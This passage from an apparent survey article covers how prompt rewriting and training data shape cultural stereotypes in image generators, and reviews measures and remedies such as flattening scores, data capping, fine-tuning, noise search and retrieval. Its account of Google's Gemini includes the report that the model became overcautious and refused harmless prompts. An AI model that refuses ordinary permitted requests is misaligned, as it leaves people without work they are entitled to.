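The Cultural Flattening Score measures whether a system adds a narrow set of words to prompts on every topic. Urman and colleagues listed the words that each rewrite added, leaving out place names and filler. They then gave each word a TF-IDF score, which is high if the system often adds the word for one place and seldom for others. The flattening score averages two shares:

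$$\text{Prev}=\frac{|\{t\in V:\text{tfidf}(t)>\tau\}|}{|V|},\qquad \text{Spread}=\frac{|\{p\in P:T\cap I_p\neq\varnothing\}|}{|P|},\qquad \text{CFS}=\frac{\text{Prev}+\text{Spread}}{2}$$

- Prevalence (Prev) is the share of distinctive words among $V$, all the different words added for a place. A word counts as distinctive if its score exceeds $\tau$, the cut-off for the top quarter of scores in that system.
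- Spread is the share of the prompts $P$ whose added words $I_p$ include at least one of $T$, the place's ten most distinctive words.

Swiss and Nordic places scored highest. Swedish prompts about Finland reached 0.55 with GPT-Image-1.5, and prompts about Switzerland scored above 0.48 in German, French and Italian. For these places, 15 to 22 percent of the added words were distinctive, but at least one of the top ten distinctive words appeared in 77 to 96 percent of prompts. The United States, Germany and Romania had the lowest average scores.

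Urman and colleagues write that only high prevalence and high spread together indicate flattening, but their formula doesn't require both. A place with a prevalence of 0.18 and a spread of 0.90 scores 0.54, higher than a place with 0.45 on each. Spread can also be high without any one word appearing everywhere, since ten words that each appear in a different 9 percent of prompts would give a spread of 0.90. The ranking changed somewhat when they tried other settings (rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.91), so small differences between countries mean little.

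The words themselves are easier to interpret. The table shows the five most distinctive ones for some of the places.

| Place and language | DALL-E 3 | GPT-Image-1.5 | Imagen 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, Arabic | pyramid, palm, sphinx, desert, galabeya | pyramid, palm, arab, desert, mosque | pyramid, koshary, palm, feluccas, galabeyas |
| Mexico, Spanish | cactus, mariachi, sombrero, papel, picado | picado, papel, talavera, mural, tacos | picado, papel, mariachi, colonial, talavera |
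| Finland, Finnish | winter, snow, lake, northern, pine | nordic, snowy, winter, snow, pine | pine, nordic, snow, birch, lake |
| Switzerland, German | alps, chalet, alpine, snow, lake | alps, alpine, mountain, snow, chalet | alps, chalet, snow, alpine, valley |
| United States, English | skyscraper, suburban, eagle, lawn, picket | suburban, porch, autumn, overhead, candid | cab, suburban, brownstone, skyscraper, oak |

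Some of these words suit some prompts. Papel picado, the cut-paper bunting of Mexican festivals, suits a party scene, and Finland has snow for much of the year. Such details become clichés when a system adds them regardless of the topic. GPT-Image-1.5 put "a lawyer in Finland" in front of snow-dusted buildings with a Finnish flag motif, and DALL-E 3 added pyramids behind a person doing sports in Egypt. Prompts about the United States also get clichés, such as picket fences and eagles, but less often.

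The researchers decided which words were stereotypical, but people from the places described may disagree. Those from the most stereotyped places also may not be the ones who mind most. In *Back to the Communities* (2025), Swiss participants recognised stereotypes in generated images of Switzerland but saw them as an idealised view that the country promotes, partly to attract tourists. Ugandan participants thought stereotypes could harm their country's tourism.

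### Whether rewriting changes the pictures

The image model might have drawn the Alps even without the rewritten prompt. To test how much difference rewriting makes, Urman and colleagues gave both the original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewrites to two open models without a built-in rewriter, SDXL Lightning (a faster version of SDXL) and FLUX.2 [dev], keeping all other settings the same. The prompts were all in English and covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India. A vision-language model described the pictures, and the researchers calculated how much each description differed from the one for the same prompt without a country.

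| Country in the prompt | SDXL, original | SDXL, rewritten | FLUX.2, original | FLUX.2, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.601 | 0.647 | 0.529 | 0.627 |
| United Kingdom | 0.647 | 0.708 | 0.588 | 0.698 |
| Australia | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.583 | 0.660 |
| India | 0.775 | 0.780 | 0.692 | 0.743 |

These are medians, and every increase except SDXL's for India was statistically significant. Any rewrite that adds detail could increase the distance, however, and the test had no comparison rewrites with neutral details. The individual words in the descriptions are better evidence that the change was cultural:

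- Deserts appeared in none of FLUX.2's Australian pictures from the original prompts and in 14.3 percent of those from the rewrites.
- "Jack", as in the Union Jack, rose from 11.7 to 39.8 percent of FLUX.2's British pictures and from 1.8 to 17.9 percent of SDXL's.
- "Suburban" rose from 1.8 to 12.9 percent of FLUX.2's American pictures.

The flattening score also rose for every country, most for the United Kingdom (by 34 percent in SDXL and 52 percent in FLUX.2). Some published scores exceed 1, which the formula doesn't allow, so they are probably sums of prevalence and spread instead of averages. The percentage increases would be the same either way.

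India is a partial exception because the image models already drew bindis and dhotis (a traditional men's garment) from the original prompts. The rewrites added other markers, such as marigolds and the Taj Mahal. The pictures of India were the furthest from the default before rewriting, and rewriting changed them the least. A developer who removed the rewriter would therefore still get many of the same clichés for India.

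The test gives good evidence that rewriting can put national clichés into pictures, but it doesn't show that rewriting affects non-Western countries more. In FLUX.2, the typical change was largest for the United States (0.084) and smallest for India (0.033), so only the comparison of texts supports the claim of unequal treatment.

Urman and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Switzerland, comparing prompts in German, French and Italian with the same prompts in English and with rewrites of the English ones. Rewriting added lederhosen and fondue, while translation alone changed mostly non-cultural details, such as billboards and stovetops. They did not run this test on the other 24 pairings. They used GPT-5.4 nano, a small language model chosen partly to save money, to rewrite prompts, so the rewrites in ChatGPT may differ. All three audited systems come from OpenAI or Google. The researchers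 informally checked 150 of the machine-written descriptions and found no invented cultural details, but the model that wrote them could still have missed real ones.

*Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) also compared pictures made with and without rewriting, to see which social values they express. One prompt described a person who had chosen between a family celebration and an enjoyable personal plan. The rewriter for HiDream-O1, an open image model, turned it into a joyful person alone on a mountain summit and left out the family. On a scale from −1 to 1, rewriting moved the pictures towards individualism by 0.13 for HiDream-O1 and 0.07 for FLUX.2. It moved a measure of the need for certainty in opposite directions in the two models, so its effect seems to depend on the rewriter. The scores come from AI judges, which agreed with human reviewers about 80 percent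 of the time on a sample of only 20 pictures.

### Instructions to show a wider range of people

Developers also use rewriting to counteract the image model's defaults. In early trials, DALL-E 3 drew mostly white, young and female people, so OpenAI tuned ChatGPT to describe more diverse people. One rewrite of the prompt "a family" in the WORLDVIEW data describes an East Asian mother, a white father, and Black, South Asian and Middle Eastern children.

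OpenAI warned that such rewriting can change a prompt's meaning and carry its own biases. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none or gave human traits to nonhuman things. Tuning the rewriting instructions raised their score from 60.8 to 64.0 on an internal test of how well rewrites followed OpenAI's guidelines. A second rewriting step would have raised the score to as much as 77.1, but OpenAI launched without it, partly to save time.

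Google had the best-known failure of this kind. In February 2024, its Gemini app began generating images of people with Google's Imagen 2 model. Users soon shared pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and complained that Gemini seemed to refuse to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google Says It Got It Wrong Over Its AI Imagery* (2024). Morris's *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024) reported the resulting pause on 22 February.

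The next day Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan published an explanation, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024), that named two faults. Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than intended and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan didn't say whether the tuning worked by rewriting prompts, so the episode is evidence about the whole system rather than prompt rewriting alone.

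The Viking and koala errors both happened because the system added a detail without checking whether it suited the request. Neither "a person walking a dog" nor "a Viking" mentions ethnicity, but the historical setting largely determines it for the Viking. A rewriter has to recognise this difference, and a general instruction to add diversity doesn't help it do so.

### How the prompt's language changes the picture

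A model can also draw different people when the same prompt is written in another language. In *Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes*, Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues (2024) tested five multilingual models with 3,630 prompts in nine languages, covering 150 occupations and 20 adjectives. They generated more than 1.8 million images and used software to label apparent gender. For each prompt, they measured how far the share of one gender was from 50 percent, and they averaged the results.

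Every model was skewed in every language, but by different amounts. MultiFusion, for example, was much more skewed in Spanish than in French. With the same seed, it drew a woman for the English "doctor" and a man for the German "Doktor". The German word can mean a male doctor or any doctor, so the two prompts aren't quite equivalent. Overall, though, the skew had no clear link to how much a language marks gender.

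Describing the job instead of naming it, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession", usually reduced the skew but didn't remove it. It also made the models less likely to draw a visible face. Low scores can be misleading, too. Prompts in languages that a model hadn't learned often gave nearly balanced results because the pictures were almost random.

Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS*, tested what happens when the prompt's language and the culture it names point in different directions, such as a Finnish prompt for a German person. They covered 171 cultural identities, 14 languages and seven open models, the newest from 2024. Their score is

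$$\text{SoS}=\cos(\bar e_c,\,e)-\cos(\bar e_l,\,e)$$

where $e$ is the picture's vector, $\bar e_c$ is the average for all pictures of that culture and $\bar e_l$ is the average for all pictures from prompts in that language. A negative score means that the picture follows the language more than the culture. Six of the seven models had negative averages, although most were small. SDXL had the lowest, at −0.048, and AltDiffusion, a multilingual model, had the only positive one, at 0.05.

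Prompts written in Finnish often produced snowy forests whatever nationality they named, and in one Stable Diffusion model more than 68 percent of the resulting images contained trees. The influence of the prompt's language grew stronger in the later layers of the two text encoders that Holtermann and colleagues examined. They suggest that an encoder with too little training in a language encodes which language a prompt is in but not what its words mean.

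In newer commercial systems, the image model may never receive the prompt in the user's language. DALL-E 3 and Imagen 4 rewrote every WORLDVIEW prompt in English, while GPT-Image-1.5 wrote 52.6 percent of its rewrites in other languages. Naming the country was enough to trigger stereotypes, because the words added for Switzerland were nearly the same for German, French and Italian prompts.

Lyu and colleagues likewise found that the prompt's language mattered less than the country it named in six recent systems, including GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana 2. Switching from English to Chinese changed each value score by at most 0.09 on average. Changing the setting from the United States to China, with the prompt still in English, raised the score for acceptance of unequal authority by 0.31 and lowered the score for individualism by 0.22. Most pictures set in China still favoured equality. The study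 measured values, not scenery or clothing, so it doesn't show whether Finnish prompts still produce snowy scenes.

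## Ways to improve images of rare and culturally specific subjects

A rewritten prompt can describe a jebena but can't show the image model what the pot looks like. Other remedies change the training data, the training procedure or the steps that turn noise into an image, and some give the model photographs during generation. Their results also help identify the cause of a failure. For example, if changing only the starting noise makes a model draw the pot correctly, its weights could already produce it.

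### Capping common subjects

OpenAI balanced CLIP's training data by keeping at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each of its 500,000 search terms. In *Demystifying CLIP Data*, Xu, Xie and colleagues (2023) reconstructed this procedure, named it MetaCLIP and published the code. They matched captions from Common Crawl against a rebuilt list of terms and found 5.6 billion matches across 1.6 billion pairs. About 3.2 percent of the terms accounted for 94.5 percent of the matches, and 114,000 terms had none.

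A term $e$ with $n_e$ matches selects each of its pairs with probability $p_e$, and a pair stays in the dataset if at least one of its terms selects it:

$$p_e=\min\left(1,\frac{20{,}000}{n_e}\right),\qquad P(\text{keep})=1-\prod_e(1-p_e)$$

"Photo" had 54 million matches, which gives it a selection probability of 0.04 percent. If "coffee" had 2 million matches and "jebena" had 500, their probabilities would be 1 percent and 100 percent. A pair captioned "photo coffee" would then have about a 1 percent chance of staying in the dataset, while one captioned "photo coffee jebena" would always stay. The cap also shrinks the dataset from 1.6 billion pairs to 400 million, so a subject that keeps all its pairs ends up with four times its former share.

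If "jebena" isn't on the list, however, its pictures count as ordinary coffee pictures, and only about five of the 500 are kept. Capping can therefore remove nearly all pictures of a rare subject that the list omits, and the list leans towards English. A successor, MetaCLIP 2, extends the method to captions in other languages, which should help with subjects that English speakers seldom write about.

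Xu and colleagues trained CLIP models on 400 million matched pairs with and without the cap. ImageNet accuracy was 65.5 percent with the cap and 60.8 percent without it. Some of that gain may have little to do with rare subjects, because the cap also removes useless captions such as "untitled photo".

The experiment used models that recognise images, so it doesn't show that capping improves models that generate them. The closest evidence for generators is the piano-and-submarine test in *Imbalance in Balance*, but that test changed repetition as well as balance.

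### Adding regional data

Capping can't add images that are missing from the training data. *Fanar 2.0* (Abbas, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt at the Qatar Computing Research Institute to fill such gaps for Arab and Islamic subjects. The team built a hierarchy of topics, including landmarks, clothing and daily life, and turned it into more than 23,000 search terms. Some terms came from prompts that users had typed into the institute's earlier system.

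The team collected over two million images from Google Images and Flickr, limiting the number per search term so that popular topics wouldn't crowd out narrow ones. About 480,000 remained after filtering. A language model then wrote captions for each image, typically ten, using the image's search term and other recorded details. This can preserve a specific name that a captioning model wouldn't recognise from the pixels.

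They then fine-tuned FLUX.1 [schnell] with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. The final run took 200,000 steps with four images per step, so the model saw each image less than twice on average. They tried over 60 training configurations to find good settings, which took much more work than the final run.

To test the result, the team wrote 1,000 prompts about Qatari, Arab and Islamic scenes, such as two men playing backgammon beside a dallah, an Arabic coffee pot. Each system generated one image per prompt, and Google's Gemini scored each image from 0 to 100 on 12 criteria.

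| System | Cultural compliance | Instruction following | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 [schnell], before fine-tuning | 78.9 | 72.7 | 78.3 |
| Fanar 2.0 | 85.5 | 78.4 | 83.8 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 78.6 | 83.5 | 84.1 |
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | 85.2 | 96.9 | 92.6 |

Fine-tuning raised the cultural score by 6.6 points without lowering the others, which suggests that a lack of regional training limited the original model. However, Fanar also rewrites prompts to add cultural constraints. It is unclear from the test description whether the rewriter was running, so it may account for some of the gain.

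Fanar scores only 0.3 points higher than ChatGPT on cultural compliance. Abbas and colleagues report an error below 0.1, but they estimated it by repeating the judging, which doesn't account for consistent errors by Gemini, the judge, or for the choice of prompts. ChatGPT, a large general system, therefore scored about the same without this dataset. The same team chose the training topics, test prompts and scoring criteria, so the test probably favours Fanar somewhat.

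### Weighting the training loss

Developers can also make rare subjects count for more without collecting anything. A class-balanced loss multiplies each pair's error by a weight that falls as its subject becomes more common:

$$L=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_{c(i)}\,\ell_i,\qquad w_c\propto\frac{1}{n_c}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the prediction error on pair $i$, $c(i)$ is its subject and $n_c$ is the number of pairs showing that subject. With 500 jebenas and 2 million teapots, an error on a jebena counts 4,000 times as much as an error on a teapot. In a batch of one jebena and 2,047 teapots, the jebena would have more weight than all the teapots combined, so training could become unstable.

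On average, this weighting has the same effect as sampling images of jebenas 4,000 times as often, so it probably shares the weakness of resampling, which made the results worse in Qin and colleagues' experiment with small images.

A web image can show a jebena, a tray and a woman at once, so it has no single class by which to weight the loss. *Imbalance in Balance* instead weights it by the gap between the model's predictions with and without the prompt, which tends to be larger for rare concepts. Rodriguez and colleagues tested their feature-separating term only on small labelled images. There is still little evidence that changing the loss can fix how a large text-to-image model draws rare subjects.

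### Fine-tuning on images chosen by community members

In *SCoFT*, Liu, Schaldenbrand and colleagues (2024) used far fewer images than Fanar but let people from each country choose them. For each of China, Korea, India, Mexico and Nigeria, they recruited at least five people who had lived there for at least five years. Each person supplied 20 to 30 captioned images. The images covered nine categories, such as food, clothing and tools, and included traditional and modern examples. This gave 150 to 200 images per country for fine-tuning Stable Diffusion.

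A model can easily memorise such a small set, so Liu and colleagues added three terms to the usual loss:

- **Memorisation penalty.** A captioning model writes several plain captions for each image. Training keeps the prediction for the contributor's detailed caption close to the average prediction for the plain ones, which makes it harder for the model to tie one caption to one photograph.
- **Perceptual loss.** The model partly removes the noise from a training image, and the result is compared with the original by its visual features. This puts more weight on objects than on exact colours.
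- **Contrast with the old model.** The original Stable Diffusion draws its own version of each photograph with the same layout. Training pulls the new picture $\hat x$ towards the contributor's photograph $x^+$ and away from the old model's version $x^-$.

The contrast term is

$$L_C=\max\big(D(\hat x,x^+)-\lambda D(\hat x,x^-)+m,\;0\big)$$

where $D$ is the distance between two pictures' features, $\lambda$ is a weight and $m$ is a margin. Take $\lambda=1$ and $m=0.2$. A picture at distance 0.6 from the photograph and 0.3 from the old version has a loss of 0.5. If training reverses those distances, the loss is zero and the pressure stops.

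Fifty-one people from the five countries ranked sets of four pictures, one from each version of the model. The table gives the average ranks, where 1 is best and 4 is worst.

| Version | Culturally representative | Least stereotypical | Least offensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion | 3.07 | 2.98 | 3.07 |
| Fine-tuned, memorisation penalty | 2.56 | 2.66 | 2.59 |
| With perceptual loss added | 2.35 | 2.34 | 2.30 |
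| With contrast term added | 1.84 | 1.91 | 1.78 |

Participants ranked the full method first in every country except India, where they preferred the version without the contrast term. CLIPScore fell from 0.813 to 0.799, so a developer who relied on it would have rejected the version that people liked best. The ranks are relative, so the top picture in a set may still be poor.

The model can't have learned hundreds of new objects from so few images. It more likely learned to choose differently among the buildings, clothes and settings it could already draw. That makes the method promising for correcting stereotypes and dated scenes, but the survey doesn't show that it would fix a badly drawn jebena. It also requires new contributors for every culture, including the many within a country as large as India.

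### Choosing the starting noise

Samuel and colleagues leave the model's weights unchanged and search for starting noise that leads to the right subject. Their method, SeedSelect, usually needs three to five reference photographs. It draws a picture, compares it with the photographs, adjusts the noise to reduce the difference and repeats. The difference is

$$L=\lambda\,\lVert\mu-v\rVert+(1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{MSE}(z^i,z_0)$$

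where $\mu$ is the average CLIP vector of the $k$ photographs and $v$ is the generated picture's CLIP vector. MSE is the mean squared difference between the compressed photograph $z^i$ and the compressed generated picture $z_0$. With $\lambda=0.9$, the search mostly follows CLIP's idea of the subject, and the second part keeps the picture looking natural.

The table compares SeedSelect with ordinary fine-tuning, using up to 50 reference photographs per class. For classes mentioned fewer than 10,000 times in LAION captions, it shows the share of pictures that classifiers recognised.

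| Collection | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Fine-tuned | SeedSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 61.4% | 76.1% |
| CUB (birds) | 52.0% | 60.9% | 80.9% |
| iNaturalist (species) | 26.9% | 34.1% | 68.8% |

The comparison with fine-tuning isn't entirely fair. The fine-tuned model used a guidance scale of 1.5, following earlier work, while SeedSelect used 7.5. Weaker guidance usually makes images follow the prompt less closely. People shown both sets of images for rare ImageNet classes also chose SeedSelect 69 percent of the time and fine-tuning 16 percent. Variety hardly changed, with recall at 0.18 compared with 0.20 for the original model.

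Finding good noise takes one to four minutes on a high-end graphics processor. A shortcut reduces this to a second or two per picture after a few minutes of preparation for each subject. The noise works only for the prompt used in the search, so "a jebena on a table" and "a jebena in a market" need separate searches. SeedSelect also copies the style of its reference images poorly, often producing realistic dogs from sketches of dogs.

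The gains fit the view that the unchanged weights can already draw many rare subjects, apart from those with only a few training examples.

### Moving from a familiar prompt to a rare one

Another group of methods needs no photographs and changes the prompt while the picture forms. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Rare-to-Frequent*, introduced R2F, which handles "a hairy frog" as follows:

1. GPT-4o identifies the unusual pairing and replaces the noun with one that suits the attribute better, as in "a hairy animal".
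2. GPT-4o rates from 1 to 5 how much fine detail the attribute needs.
3. The image model alternates between the familiar and the rare prompt, one step at a time. In a run of 50 steps, this lasts 5 steps at level 1, which suits a simple shape, and 40 steps at level 5, which suits a fine texture.
4. The original prompt guides the remaining steps.

Park and colleagues explain the benefit with a two-dimensional example, with one dimension for the attribute and one for the object. Correct pictures of a furry frog lie around (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The image model has learned what a frog looks like but is very uncertain about the fur, so its spread along the attribute dimension is 20. It has learned furry dogs perfectly, and those lie around (0, 10).

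Mixing the two predictions, with a weight of 0.8 on the frog, moves the centre slightly towards the dog, to (0, 2). This introduces a small error in the object but greatly improves the attribute, because the uncertainty about the fur shrinks from 20 to about 2.2. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far apart two distributions are, falls from 19 to about 2.3.

On RareBench, a set of 320 prompts for rare combinations, R2F raised Stable Diffusion 3's average score from 61.5 to 75.7 with GPT-4o as the judge. Average human ratings rose less, from about 67 to 74. GPT-4o had also planned the prompts, and every picture used the same random seed, so the human ratings are probably the better guide to the improvement.

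Simply paraphrasing the prompt with GPT-4o scored higher than R2F on prompts about actions, such as "a yawning crab" (85.6 against 80.0), but much lower on prompts about properties, shapes and textures. Clearer wording can therefore fix some combinations, but paraphrasing did not fix others, such as a violin with an axe-shaped body.

### What the newer methods change

*Score Replacement with Bounded Deviation for Rare Prompt Generation*, from May 2025, replaces R2F's alternation between familiar and rare prompts with a gradual transition from one to the other. ADAPT, from March 2026, addresses the randomness of GPT-4o's answers, which can give the same prompt a different schedule each time. Lee and colleagues drop the familiar prompt when the model's attention to the distinguishing words has spread out enough. They also replace the switching text summary that steers the whole picture with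 a single blend, built from the part of the rare prompt's vector that the familiar prompt doesn't share.

These changes and an extra push towards the attribute raised the RareBench average from 75.7 to 83.1. Most of that gain came from parts other than the new timing, which added between 0.9 and 2.7 points depending on which other parts were already in place. The method still uses GPT-4o to select the familiar prompt.

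Two methods from July 2026 try to keep the object intact. Jiang and colleagues argue that R2F's familiar prompts bring in unwanted features. To draw "a bearded apple", R2F may start from a bearded person, and the apple comes out misshapen. Their method, CI-Diff, amplifies the difference between the predictions for the rare prompt and the plain object:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{guided}}+s_{\text{rare}}\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t\,|\,\text{bearded apple})-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t\,|\,\text{apple})\big]$$

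It also generates an image of an ordinary apple first and uses that apple's outline to hold the shape. This requires an extra image and three predictions at each step, instead of the two that ordinary guidance needs.

*RADIANCE* (Ni, Huang and colleagues, 2026) checks the image while it forms. For "a thorny dolphin", the model first makes one reference image for "thorny" and one for the dolphin. CLIP compares the forming image with both at every step. If the thorns begin to fade early on, the system strengthens the thorn reference and suppresses the dolphin one, and it does the reverse if the dolphin begins to disappear. *DCR* (May 2026) applies a related idea to scenes such as a snowy beach, removing the part of the guidance that steers the image back toward the kind of beach the model usually generates.

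These methods mainly target rare combinations, so their gains may not carry over to real cultural objects that the model has barely learned. For a jebena, R2F would probably choose "coffee pot" or "teapot" as the familiar prompt, which is what the model already draws by mistake. RADIANCE would compare the image with a reference generated by the same model, so an incorrect jebena could become the standard. CI-Diff might strengthen the long neck, but only if the model has learned it at least weakly.

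### Retrieving reference photographs

Retrieval supplies knowledge the model lacks. For example, the system searches an image collection for "jebena", picks a few results and gives them to the model along with the prompt. *MV-RAG* uses this approach to generate images of rare objects from several angles.

One way to feed in the photographs is IP-Adapter, the add-on that RADIANCE uses for its references. It gives the picture a second source of information beside the text:

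$$h'=A(h,\text{text})+s\,A(h,\text{photograph})$$

Here $h$ holds the picture's features at one layer, $A$ is the attention operation and $s$ sets the photograph's influence. A high $s$ copies the pot's shape more faithfully but may also copy the table, lighting and camera angle. Unlike fine-tuning, retrieval can cover a new subject as soon as someone adds a photograph of it.

SeedSelect's results show how much correct photographs can help, but the method used photographs from labelled collections. An automatic search may give the model a picture of the wrong object to follow, because web captions often don't match their pictures and searches for rare names return fewer good results.

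Images retrieved from the web can be accurate and still mislead if most of them are tourist photographs. The system would then reproduce the web's imbalance even if its training data were balanced. Limiting the number of results per website and including sources in local languages would probably help, though neither ensures that residents took the photographs.

ChatGPT Images 2.0 can search the web before drawing. Measuring how much search helps would require running the same cultural prompts on the same system with search on and off, then asking people who know the objects to judge the pictures. The studies by Rege, Nayak, Ochieng and their colleagues don't include that comparison.

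### Consent, ownership and tokenism

Improving the data for a culture often requires more photographs of its people, who may not have agreed to that use. Abbas and colleagues record licensing information "when available". A sample record from their collection names two men at a cycling ceremony, mentions a young girl and includes a Getty Images credit. Their filter for watermarks and logos may have removed that picture, but they used it to improve image quality, not to check permission. Liu and colleagues let contributors supply links from Google searches, so contributors hadn't always taken the images they chose.

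A community may object to an image of a ceremony or a sacred object even if the photographer holds the copyright and has licensed it. Retrieval makes such objections easier to address because the operator can delete a photograph from the collection and list the sources of each generated image, whereas removing one photograph's influence from a trained model is much harder.

Tokenism is a risk whenever a few people or symbols stand for a whole culture. Five contributors can correct obvious mistakes, but they can't represent every region, religion and class in Nigeria or India. A developer could also use their involvement to advertise a model as culturally accurate without giving them any say over later versions.

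Fine-tuning can also replace one narrow default with another. Abbas and colleagues present it as a strength that Fanar more reliably dresses men in Arab settings in a thobe (a long robe) and ghutra (a headscarf). That suits many scenes in Qatar, but many men in Beirut or Tunis wear neither. The researchers' scoring criteria include correct clothing and modesty, so a model could score higher by making Arab men look more alike.
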